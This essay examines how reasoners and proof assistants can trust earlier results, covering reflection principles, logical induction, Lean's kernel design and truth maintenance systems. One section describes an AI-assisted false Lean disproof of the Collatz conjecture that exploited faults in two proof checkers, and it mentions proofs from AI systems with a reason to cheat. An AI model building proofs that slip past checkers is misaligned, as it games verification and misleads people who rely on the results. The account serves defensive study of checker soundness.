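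Neither principle gives the student much on its own. Horsten seems right to object that the second is already a weak form of uniform reflection, so it needs a defence that Łełyk and Nicolai do not fully supply. But their argument does show that the leap comes when the student goes from a separate guarantee for each proof to one guarantee for them all.

### Positions that stop at a theory

Dean denies that a rational person has to take that step. He points to positions that give a coherent reason to accept a theory but nothing beyond it. A finitist following the mathematician David Hilbert accepts only reasoning about finite objects. Many philosophers identify this reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA. The philosopher Daniel Isaacson argues that PA contains exactly the truths that people can recognise from their grasp of the natural numbers alone.

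Horsten replies that the finitist doesn't regard a typical reflection principle as meaningful. She can't state in her language that a proof exists among infinitely many candidates, and she can't be obliged to accept something she doesn't understand. This reply works less well for consistency, which she can express without claiming that anything exists, by writing "*n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1" and leaving *n* unspecified.

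Isaacson agrees that PA is consistent, but he thinks that people need further concepts to see this, such as the concept of a set of numbers or of a formal proof. His position counts against Feferman's stronger claim that the grounds for accepting PA and for accepting its consistency are the same, but it doesn't show that someone may accept PA and doubt its consistency.

Dean also notes that a reflection principle for an arithmetical theory is typically equivalent to a form of induction along an ordering longer than the natural numbers. He sees no reason why everyone who accepts the theory must have grounds for this further induction. Horsten replies that one of two equivalent claims can be easier to justify than the other. This weakens Dean's argument but doesn't provide the missing grounds.

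### An entitlement to reflect

*On Reflection* (Horsten, 2021) proposes that reflecting on a theory can give someone a warrant to believe new principles without justifying them. The proposal relies on the notion of entitlement. Horsten's later book describes how a mathematician who has never thought about whether Peano arithmetic is consistent could come to believe that it is.

A reasoner who accepts Peano Arithmetic (PA) first notices that she is disposed to believe whatever PA proves. She then asks what would happen if she derived a contradiction, and realises that she would have to give up some of her axioms. So she has been relying on PA's consistency all along. She can now either believe that PA is consistent or trust it less. Horsten argues that she can't rationally remain completely certain of every axiom while treating a contradiction as a real possibility. If she keeps her full commitment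 to PA, she is entitled to believe that it is consistent. Finally, she checks that the arithmetical sentence about proof codes expresses this belief.

Horsten doesn't regard this as a proof of consistency, or even an argument for it. The process works only if the reasoner was justified in believing the axioms in the first place. Suppose someone believes whatever a guru tells him simply because he assumes the guru is holy. He might notice his reliance and conclude that the guru is reliable, but he would not be entitled to that conclusion.

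Horsten's proposal explains why someone who is already sure of Peano arithmetic (PA) should not hesitate over its consistency, but it gives her no new evidence that PA is consistent. Thinking it over could just as reasonably make her less confident, and Horsten knows mathematicians who hold back in this way about standard set theory. He offers the proposal for consistency and perhaps local reflection, and has no general solution for stronger principles.

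### The price of one step in higher-order logic

Higher-order logic (HOL) is more expressive than PA, and several proof-checking programs use it. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Kumar, presents software that proves statements of the form "if HOL proves φ, then φ" inside HOL itself, using one extra assumption.

The method uses two copies of the logic. The outer copy contains a description of the inner copy as a mathematical object and a model for it, a structure in which each inner sentence is true or false. An earlier theorem shows that everything the inner copy proves is true in every model. For a given φ, the software proves that the inner version of φ is true in this model exactly when φ itself holds outside it. Together, these results let a reasoner infer φ from "the inner copy proves φ".

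To construct the model, Fallenstein and Kumar make an extra assumption, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountably infinite size that can't be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set, or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists have studied such cardinals for a long time, but the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't prove that they exist. The assumption is stronger than a model of HOL strictly requires, so it sets an upper limit on what one step needs to assume. By Gödel's theorem, the step needs some extra assumption.

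The assumption also lets the reasoner trust only proofs that do not use it. To trust proofs that assume *n* inaccessible cardinals, she must assume *n* + 1.

Fallenstein and Kumar apply this to an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. It installs a version only if it receives a proof that, for every number *t*, if *t* nested inaccessible cardinals exist, then that version and its successors will behave safely through *t* updates. Suppose the owners want safety through five updates and assume five such cardinals. The owners need the fifth cardinal to trust a proof that uses the other four. Only four updates remain after the first, so those four cardinals are enough.

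Because the two numbers decrease together, every version can apply the same test to its successor. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's scheme, by contrast, each version had to reason in a weaker theory than the one before. But if the owners want a guarantee for any number of updates, they have to assume that there are *t* nested inaccessible cardinals for every *t*. They can get this by assuming an even larger infinite size, called a Mahlo cardinal.

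### Betting on mathematics

Horsten's mathematician is completely certain of her axioms, but the student is rarely that certain of her lemmas. Small doubts about each lemma add up across a notebook, as they do across the steps of a proof, so she can reasonably believe each lemma without believing that they are all true. It makes more sense for a reasoner like her to ask how likely her conclusions are to be right.

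*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. Unlike an ideal Bayesian, it doesn't have to be certain of every theorem from the start. A slow theorem-proving program supplies it with new theorems, which it tries to predict before they arrive.

The reasoner's probabilities serve as prices. If it gives φ a probability of 60%, anyone can buy or sell, for 60 cents, a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day based on the prices. It is efficient if its running time on day *n* is at most polynomial in *n*. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited loss.

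This condition forces the reasoner to learn. Suppose a simple program generates an endless list of theorems, and the reasoner keeps pricing them at 60 cents long before it sees any proofs. A trader could buy a share in each theorem, wait for the proof and gain 40 cents every time. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price such theorems close to $1 in advance. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, it will learn to assign a probability of about 10% to a particular distant digit being 7.

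Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the condition. Their program simulates a growing collection of traders, each with a limited budget, and combines them into one. On day *n*, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the mathematical questions turn out. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, the combined trader can gain at most a dollar in total. Such prices always exist because traders must respond gradually to price changes and can't switch suddenly from buying to selling.

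### Trusting a later self

A logical inductor's probability for a sentence is close to its present estimate of what that probability will be later, but this doesn't mean it trusts its later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, gives the example of a reasoner who is 50% confident of φ and expects to work out the answer later and then believe the opposite. Its expected future probability is still 50%, although it thinks its future self will be wrong whether or not φ is true.

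The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly,

Pr_now(φ | Pr_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". If a logical inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of φ, it is now about 95% confident or more, even if φ seems unlikely at present. This resembles van Fraassen's principle of deferring to one's future credences.

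The rule leads to a paradox if it is read with perfect precision. Let φ be the sentence "Tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below one half." If the reasoner supposes that tomorrow's probability will be exactly one half, then φ is false, and it should give φ a probability near 0 today. But the rule would require a probability of at least about 0.49, because one half is more than 0.49.

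The actual theorem avoids this by replacing the condition that switches from "no" to "yes" exactly at *p* with one that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a narrow range. Today's reasoner can suppose that tomorrow's probability will be extremely close to one half, but not that it will fall on a particular side of it.

This is enough because trading pushes a logical inductor's price for φ toward 50 cents. Traders would buy φ if its price tomorrow were clearly below 50 cents, since φ would then be true, and sell if the price were clearly above, since φ would then be false. Once the reasoner has learned this pattern, the price settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below. So if today's reasoner supposes only that tomorrow's probability will be very near one half, its own probability for φ is also about one half, and the rule holds.

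### What each route delivers

A reasoner who adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) as an axiom can prove it in one line, but a logical inductor that receives PA's theorems never becomes certain of it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability the inductor assigns to PA's consistency settles strictly between 0 and 1, because PA, assuming it is sound, can neither prove nor refute its own consistency.

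The inductor does, however, learn to trust PA for proofs of limited length. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day *n* that no proof of up to *f*(*n*) symbols ends in a contradiction approaches 1 as *n* increases. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that a program that assumed every theory was consistent until it saw a contradiction would do equally well here. Unlike that program, the inductor can also learn to distrust inconsistent theories before anyone finds the contradiction, provided that an efficient program can list those theories.

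The second route avoids the extra axiom but gives up certainty, and its guarantees concern only the long run. Changing a logical inductor's probabilities on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so the theory doesn't limit how wrong it may be on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their program as theoretically interesting but impractical, since it wastes computing power and may take extremely long to reach good estimates. The owners of the self-replacing operating system would still need the first route for a guarantee about the next update.

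### A self that has forgotten

The self-trust theorem applies only to later selves. It suits a reasoner that never loses a theorem, so that its later self has seen more theorems and had more time to think. By Friday, the student has had more time but has lost her proof, so the theorem gives her no reason on Monday to defer to what she will think on Friday. Nor does it give her a reason on Friday to defer to what she thought on Monday, since that would mean trusting an earlier self.

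She could instead treat her earlier self as an outside source. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many results without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In their version of the story, Hardy verifies enough of these results to start trusting later ones whose proofs are beyond him. Similarly, a logical inductor that received an endless supply of lemmas from the student's notebook and eventually saw which were theorems would learn how reliable the notebook is. If 95% were theorems and no efficient test could identify them in advance, it would assign a new lemma a probability of about 95%.

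This is an idealised form of the check she could make by re-proving a sample of old lemmas. It requires her to keep finding out whether some of those lemmas are true, so a record of past credences with no later checks would not be enough.

### Arguments that an argument exists

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, discuss another way for mathematical reasoning to yield probabilities. They want a program called a heuristic estimator, which would read a claim and some arguments, as a proof checker does. A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a proof, but the estimator would always give its best guess and revise it when it read another argument.

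The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If *x* being prime had no bearing on whether *x* + 2 is prime, there should be about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100. An estimator could use this figure until someone pointed out a connection between the two. For example, if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. With all known corrections, the estimate rises by about 30%.

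The same reasoning predicts that the range contains about one pair of consecutive primes, *x* and *x* + 1. It contains none, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues list six properties a good estimator should have, such as giving the same answer when someone repeats an argument, and they know of no estimator that has all six.

Should such an estimator also respond to an argument that a good argument for φ exists? The student's one-word note is evidence of this kind, and it can raise her credence in φ without proving it. But the example of the consecutive primes shows that a false claim can have a plausible argument, which a single further observation can overturn. So a note that reads "found a convincing argument" should raise her credence less than one that reads "proved", unless she also recorded which objections she had considered.

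## How proof assistants reuse theorems they have already checked

The word "proved" in the student's notebook is weak evidence partly because she could write it beside a guess. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, can be stricter about what it stores. It also stores far more. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for the proof assistant Lean, has about 2.5 million lines, and nobody could use it if Lean had to recheck everything each new proof depends on.

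### Keeping theorems and discarding proofs

Robin Milner ran into the storage problem in 1972 with his first proof assistant, Stanford LCF. Paulson (2022) recounts in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the computer could address little more than 1 MB, which dozens of researchers shared, and that stored proofs easily filled it. In the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept the theorems and threw the proofs away. The program carried out each step without recording it, like a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the start of a proof to make room for the rest.

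This would be risky if any part of the program could put a theorem into memory. Milner therefore made "theorem" an abstract data type, a kind of data that other code can use but can create only through a fixed list of operations. In LCF those operations are the axioms and inference rules of the logic. One of them takes the theorems φ → χ and φ and returns the theorem χ. Users can write their own programs that call the operations millions of times to search for a proof. A bug in such a program may stop it from finding a proof, but can't make it produce a theorem that doesn't follow, because the programming language rejects any other way of creating one.

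LCF stores a theorem without its proof, but only a completed proof can create the theorem. Löb's theorem is no obstacle to using it, just as it is no obstacle to a student using a lemma she has checked herself. The user does have to trust the kernel, the small part of the program that alone decides whether to accept a proof. A sceptic who doesn't trust the kernel can inspect only the proof's source text, which he would have to run again.

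Other proof assistants, including Lean and Rocq, keep a proof object, which records every low-level inference. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk say that a system meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, if a small independent program can check its proofs. A sceptic who writes that program himself has to trust only the program and the logic. In the notation of explicit proofs, LCF keeps φ, while these systems also keep a *t* for which *t*:φ holds.

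Paulson wants source texts that people can read as well. A mathematician could then follow the argument without trusting any program, and might notice a wrong definition because the steps would not go as expected.

### Harrison on reflection and Pollack on belief

An LCF-style program has to carry out every inference each time it uses a procedure, no matter how often the procedure has worked before. Several researchers proposed using reflection to avoid this. A user would prove once that the procedure is correct, and the program would then accept its answers without carrying out the inferences. John Harrison surveyed these proposals in 1995 and concluded that nobody had shown either that the LCF approach was inadequate or that reflection was useful in practice.

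One reason to agree with him is that finding an answer often takes much more work than justifying it. To prove that 1,022,117 is not prime, a program can look for factors by any method, even an unreliable one, and then prove in the logic that 1,009 × 1,013 = 1,022,117. A user can also reuse a general theorem by proving it once and applying it to each new case. Solovay's artificial sentence shows that such methods can't always replace reflection. These methods also help less with proofs that are mostly calculation. For such proofs, Lean's kernel can run some procedures itself while checking the proof, which saves steps but leaves more room for errors in the kernel.

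A few years later Robert Pollack asked how someone could believe Fermat's Last Theorem based on a machine-checked proof. He distinguished whether the text is a proof in the formal system, which a program can check, from whether it proves what we meant, which only a person who understands the definitions can judge. Pollack also accepted that trusting a computer's result takes some empirical knowledge, since a computer is a physical object. Chisholm had said much the same about trusting one's memory during a long proof.

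Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a good example of the second question. The Lean sentence "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*" looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the sentence is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. Sometimes the formal statement is true but isn't the advertised one. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

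### One lemma's path through Lean

Suppose the student states Monday's lemma in Lean:

`theorem monday (p a b : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p ∣ a * b) : p ∣ a ∨ p ∣ b`

The labels `hp` and `h` mark her two assumptions, that *p* is prime and that it divides *ab*. She writes the proof below this line, usually as a series of short commands. She has to make sure the statement means what she intends, because no later step checks this.

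A component called the elaborator expands her commands into a full proof object, and the kernel checks that object against the statement. The kernel should reject a bad proof, so she doesn't have to trust the elaborator's proofs, but she does have to trust the kernel and the compiler, supporting software and machine that run it. Once the kernel accepts the lemma, it adds the name and statement to its list of available theorems. If a later proof uses `monday`, the kernel looks up its statement without rechecking its proof.

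Lean then saves the lemma in a compiled file. When Friday's file imports the lemma, Lean loads it from the compiled file without rechecking it, so the student now also relies on nobody having altered that file. If the compiled file comes from a stranger, someone could have tampered with it, since an attacker can write one directly without going through the elaborator.

Compiled files generally work only with the version of Lean that made them, so the kernel has to check a library again when its maintainers upgrade. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how 26 Lean files on one small website fared under a newer version. Two no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others now depended on the axiom of choice, which their web pages did not list among the axioms used. Lean's own library had changed, though nobody had edited the files, and Lean now found a different proof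 of a basic fact about numbers.

To check the lemma independently, the student can export it with everything it depends on and give it to another program. Since October 2026 the command `lake check` has done this inside a sandbox, which limits what a stranger's code can do to her computer. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a stricter setting that runs four additional kernels. If the exported statement still matches hers, she no longer has to trust the compiled file, only that the checkers haven't all made a mistake about the same proof.

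### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two faults that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a contradiction. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July (Lean, 2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who could do that already had more direct ways to cheat. The fault did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

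The second fault was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, Fallenstein's co-author on reflection for HOL, published what appeared to be a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

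The fault was in how the kernel handles new data types. A user might define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees, which puts the tree type inside another type, "list". The kernel generates a helper type for such definitions. If the outer type had a parameter that its members never used, the kernel left that parameter out of the helper type and never checked it. Someone could hide a malformed expression in that parameter and use it to derive a contradiction.

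Lean's front end would have caught the malformed expression, so honest users were unlikely to encounter the fault. Exploiting it required a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura rejects this because a proof is not safe if its safety depends on an untrusted component never building something bad.

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did check the expression that the official kernel skipped, but the version that accepted the proof was out of date and had an unrelated fault, which had been fixed only a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof exploited both faults by hiding from the official kernel an expression designed to pass the old version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't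 rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's fault. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

De Moura's postmortem does not call for a recheck of existing libraries. That seems reasonable for libraries built through the ordinary front end, and maintainers who moved to the repaired version had to rebuild theirs anyway. The danger was greater for proofs from people or AI systems with a reason to cheat. The Lean release notes of 28 July advise anyone who checks such proofs to update nanoda as well.

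More faults were found in August, several of them by Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, working with the company's AI models. One concerned the kernel's reuse of its own earlier results. To save time, the kernel stored which expressions it had found to be equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it then treated A and C as equal too. This inference is valid, but the kernel's equality test sometimes fails to detect that two expressions are equal. The test could therefore fail for A and C if the kernel compared them first, but succeed if it had already compared the other two pairs. According to the Lean notes of 21 August, a proof built to exploit this made two parts of a definition disagree and derived a contradiction. Every stored equality was true, but the kernel's results had come to depend on which comparisons it had already made. It now uses a stored result only for the exact pair it compared.

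### Whether a second checker helps

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the Collatz affair as evidence against storing proof objects. He knew of no independent checker that had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. De Moura concluded the opposite two days later, because Kumar's proof had needed two different faults in two programs.

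The later evidence mostly supports de Moura. Nanoda rejected both of the proofs that exploited the kernel's memory of equalities, and it had already caught the errors Selsam found in July. But people had built these proofs to test the kernel, so they do not show how often a second checker catches errors in ordinary work. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted another false proof from August.

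If two checkers each accept one in a thousand bad proofs, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million. If the second accepts a tenth of the bad proofs that the first accepts, both will accept about one in ten thousand. These figures assume that bad proofs arise by accident. An attacker can search for a proof that gets past both, so two checkers protect much better against honest mistakes than against cheating.

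Breitner, who works on Lean, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless asked to. He still thought the real remedy was a checker with a proof of its own correctness. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote such a checker, con-leche, and its correctness proof under his supervision. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the people who rushed to check it used con-leche.

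Con-leche's correctness proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent, as one would expect from Gödel's theorem. The proof was checked by the official Lean kernel, whose faults con-leche is supposed to make up for. This apparent circularity is a limited problem, because a fault in the kernel would have to have spoiled this one proof, which people can examine closely and run through other checkers. Without con-leche, such a fault could affect any proof in any library. The correctness proof does not cover the compiler and supporting software that run con-leche, so Breitner had AI translate the checker into another language, Rust, to make it unlikely that both versions suffer from the same fault.

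Paulson prefers a kernel that does less. In the HOL family of proof assistants, users construct data types and recursive functions outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. This protects well against the type of fault Kumar exploited. But a small kernel can still contain an error, and stored proofs let users look for its effects without rerunning every source file.

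### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians had relied on the classification of finite simple groups for decades before a computer checked its proof. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and all finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. Under the classification, each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Mathematicians announced its completion in 1983, but a gap remained until 2004, when two of them filled it with a 1,221-page proof.

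In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean version of about 43 million lines. Dozens of AI agents had written it in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, such as misprints or missing assumptions. There were also 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages.

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on to show that its list is complete. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion used in the 1986 proof. One counterexample is PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements, according to the Chinese news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (虎嗅网, 2026). Axiom repaired the argument with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, proving a new theorem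 in the process.

The Unbalanced Group Theorem turned out to be true. For forty years, people who cited it were in the same position as the student whose Monday proof skips a case but whose lemma is correct. Work that used only the theorem's statement needs no correction, though work that borrowed the false assertion from inside the proof may. Axiom was able to repair all the errors it found, which fits Avigad's view that mathematics has safeguards beyond getting each step right. If any single error were fatal, a proof of 15,000 pages would almost certainly fail.

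Pollack's second question is harder to settle for a theorem of this size. According to Xena, the meaning of the formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and most of the 26 exceptions are not yet in Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have checked. The author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom had proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition wrongly excluded one of the 26 groups, the list would be incomplete, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition were too broad and admitted groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove, and every kernel would accept the proof.

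The smaller results inside a large formal proof need the same care. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of Anthropic's Lean proof of that theorem with the papers it draws on. He found no mathematical errors, but some intermediate results covered only the special curves the proof needed, while the papers stated them more generally. Anyone reusing one of these results should therefore read its Lean statement rather than assume it matches the theorem in the paper.

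## Tracking what a conclusion depends on and deciding when to recheck it

Mathematicians have no complete index of the other work that borrowed the false assertion in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Similarly, when the lecturer withdraws the fact about remainders on Wednesday, the student has to work out which lines in her notebook relied on it.

### Storing conclusions with their supports

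In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a program, now known as a truth maintenance system, that keeps track of this automatically. It runs alongside another program that does the reasoning. Whenever the reasoning program draws an inference, the truth maintenance system stores the conclusion together with the beliefs it came from. Suppose the student uses one for five beliefs:

| Belief | Recorded support | After A is withdrawn |
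|---|---|---|
| A. The fact about remainders | Lecture notes | Out |
| B. The product of two odd numbers is odd | Textbook | In |
| C. The lemma | A | Out |
| D. A whole number factors into primes in only one way | C | Out |
| E. The square root of 2 is irrational | Either C or B | In |

The system marks a belief "in" if at least one of its supports holds, and "out" otherwise. When the student withdraws A, the lemma loses its only support, so D loses its support too. E stays in because it has a second proof that uses B instead of the lemma. "Out" means only that she has no recorded reason to believe the lemma, not that the lemma is false. If the lecturer reinstates A on Thursday, the lemma and D come back in without anyone rederiving them, because the system still has a record of their supports.

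Recorded supports can be circular. The lemma, C, also follows from D, so the student could record D as a second support for C. If she then withdrew A, C and D would support only each other. Doyle (1992) explains in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* that his system keeps a belief only if a noncircular argument leads to it from basic beliefs, so it would still drop both.

A support can also include an exception, such as "accept what the lecture notes say unless the lecturer withdraws it". If the reasoning program reports a contradiction, the system traces the contradiction back to assumptions of this kind and drops one.

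*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that instead labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. The lemma's label contains only {A}, while E's label contains {A} and {B}. As DeCoste (1991) defines them, labels leave out any set that is known to be contradictory or contains more than it needs, so {A, B} does not appear. To find what survives without A, the student looks for beliefs whose label has a set that doesn't include A. She can also keep contradictory assumptions and compare what follows from each. But labels can become very long. If a theorem uses ten lemmas, each with two independent supports, its label may need 1,024 sets.

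These records save work even when nobody withdraws anything. De Kleer describes a puzzle with three unknowns, each either 0 or 1, in which trying a value takes a long calculation. Testing all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which changes the most recent choice first, takes 14, and de Kleer shows that eight of those are easy to avoid.

A truth maintenance system does not check whether an inference is valid. If Monday's proof skipped a case, the system would still record that A supports the lemma and would keep the lemma marked as accepted for as long as A was. It also can't trace a dependency that nobody recorded.

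### Harman's case against keeping records

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that people cannot keep such records and should not clutter their minds by trying. Feldman (1989) explains in a review that Harman was attacking the "foundations theory", which requires people to abandon any belief they can no longer adequately justify. Since people forget most of their justifications, they would have to abandon most of their beliefs. Harman concluded that a person should abandon a belief only when she positively believes that her reasons for it are no good.

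According to Doyle, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors also argued that tracking the sources of beliefs takes enormous effort and brings little benefit, because people rarely withdraw the justification for a belief.

Doyle replies that Gärdenfors never compared the work of updating reasons with the work required by his own alternative, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant a person should be to give them up. That ranking has to change as new inferences come in, and if it captures everything the reasons do, updating it should take about as much work as updating the reasons. A truth maintenance system's running time grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs when supports have no exceptions, and exponentially when they do. Doyle also points out that a reasoner can record reasons without having to act on them every time, and a later system of his consults them only when that seems convenient.

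Harman's argument is strongest for a person relying on her own memory. It is much weaker for a notebook, where writing "uses remainders, lecture 4" takes a few seconds. Even if only one support in a thousand is ever withdrawn, such a note may be worth writing if a bad lemma would waste days of her work. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, also warns against Harman's general habit of inferring that one method of revising beliefs must be rational because its rival is too hard. The student can't record the support for everything she believes, but she can record it for the thirty lemmas she uses most.

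Feldman replies that a good track record can replace a lost justification, as it does for his belief that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But if he has neither a forecast nor a record of predicting the weather correctly, he considers his belief that Sunday will be sunny to be unjustified, although he could keep it under Harman's theory.

### Beliefs that survive the loss of their evidence

Harman drew partly on experiments in which people kept beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was worthless. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two such experiments with a total of 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity. The researchers then gave them scores decided in advance, telling some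 that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others only 10.

The researchers then explained to the participants that their scores had been assigned at random. The participants accepted this, but those who had heard the high score still rated their ability higher and expected to do better in future than those who had heard the low one. In the second experiment, other students watched the test and overheard the explanation. Ross and colleagues report that these observers' impressions of the participants also persisted.

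These participants knew where their beliefs came from, since the researchers had just told them. Their beliefs probably persisted because they had already built other beliefs on the score. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, people spontaneously explain what they have been told, and they remember the explanations after the original claim is retracted. For example, a participant with a high score might have concluded that her friends confided in her because she was unusually perceptive. After learning that the score was false, she might have mistaken the fact that they confided in her for independent evidence that she was perceptive. A truth maintenance system would have kept the fact about her friends but withdrawn the explanation, because the explanation depended on the score.

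Harman took such results to show that people do not keep track of what supports their beliefs, so keeping the belief can be rational. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that keeping it is irrational even by Harman's own standard, because the debriefing gives participants a positive reason to think that their grounds were bad. This argument is convincing for the belief about the score, but it is less clear that it applies to beliefs a participant no longer connects with the score, and those beliefs may sustain her opinion of herself.

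Ross and colleagues found that participants' false impressions of themselves mostly disappeared when the researchers also explained how such impressions outlast their evidence. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) report that standard debriefings generally don't fully undo the effects of false feedback, and that debriefings that include this explanation work better. In *Unringing the bell*, a study that planted false memories, 52% of participants believed before the debriefing that an invented event had happened to them, and 6.8% believed it immediately afterward. The false memories faded more slowly, with about 14% of participants reporting one before the debriefing, 11% just after it and 6% three days later.

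### When a check is worth its cost

Dependency records tell the student which conclusions to reconsider when a support fails. But Monday's proof may contain a mistake even if its supports all stand, and she can find that only by checking. A check is worth making when

*p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·M* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the conclusion is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, and *L* is the loss she avoids by catching it. If the conclusion is correct, the check raises a false alarm with probability *f*. She loses *M* from each false alarm and *c* from running the check.

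Suppose there is a 2% chance that the lemma is wrong, in which case she would waste 1,000 minutes on Friday's theorem. Reading through the proof takes 10 minutes and catches 90% of errors. It also wrongly condemns 1% of correct lemmas, and each time this happens she spends 100 minutes finding a way around a lemma that was fine. The check is then worth

0.02 × 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.98 × 0.01 × 100 ≈ 17 minutes,

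so she should spend the 10 minutes.

If the proof passes, the chance that the lemma is wrong falls to

0.02 × 0.1 / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.002.

A second check of the same quality, with independent errors, would save her about 1.85 minutes on average but lose her 1 minute to false alarms, so it is worth only about 0.85 minutes. It would be worth making only if she stood to lose more than about 5,900 minutes, compared with 610 for the first check.

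Even 0.85 is too optimistic if she just reads the proof again, because she may overlook a skipped case for the same reason as before. Suppose the second reading catches only 45% of the errors that the first one missed. It then saves her about 0.93 minutes on average, which is less than she loses to false alarms, so she would do better to skip it even if it took no time. If the second reading repeats the first one exactly, a pass gives her no new evidence. If she counts it as evidence anyway, she will put the chance of an error at about one in 5,000, when it is still about one in 500.

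A weaker check of a different kind can be more useful. Trying the lemma on a few small numbers might catch only half of the remaining errors, but if it almost never raises a false alarm, it is worth spending up to about a minute on, and it may take less.

Dependency records help her estimate the numbers in the rule. If thirty results rely on the lemma and she would lose 30,000 minutes to an error, even the second independent check is worth about 55 minutes. If the lecturer withdraws the fact about remainders, she should raise *p*, and at a 10% chance of error the first check is worth about 89 minutes instead of 17.

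### Hume's regress as a series of checks

The student has to estimate the 2% somehow, perhaps by re-proving a sample of old lemmas, and that estimate may be wrong. Correcting for that possibility would start Hume's endless series of corrections.

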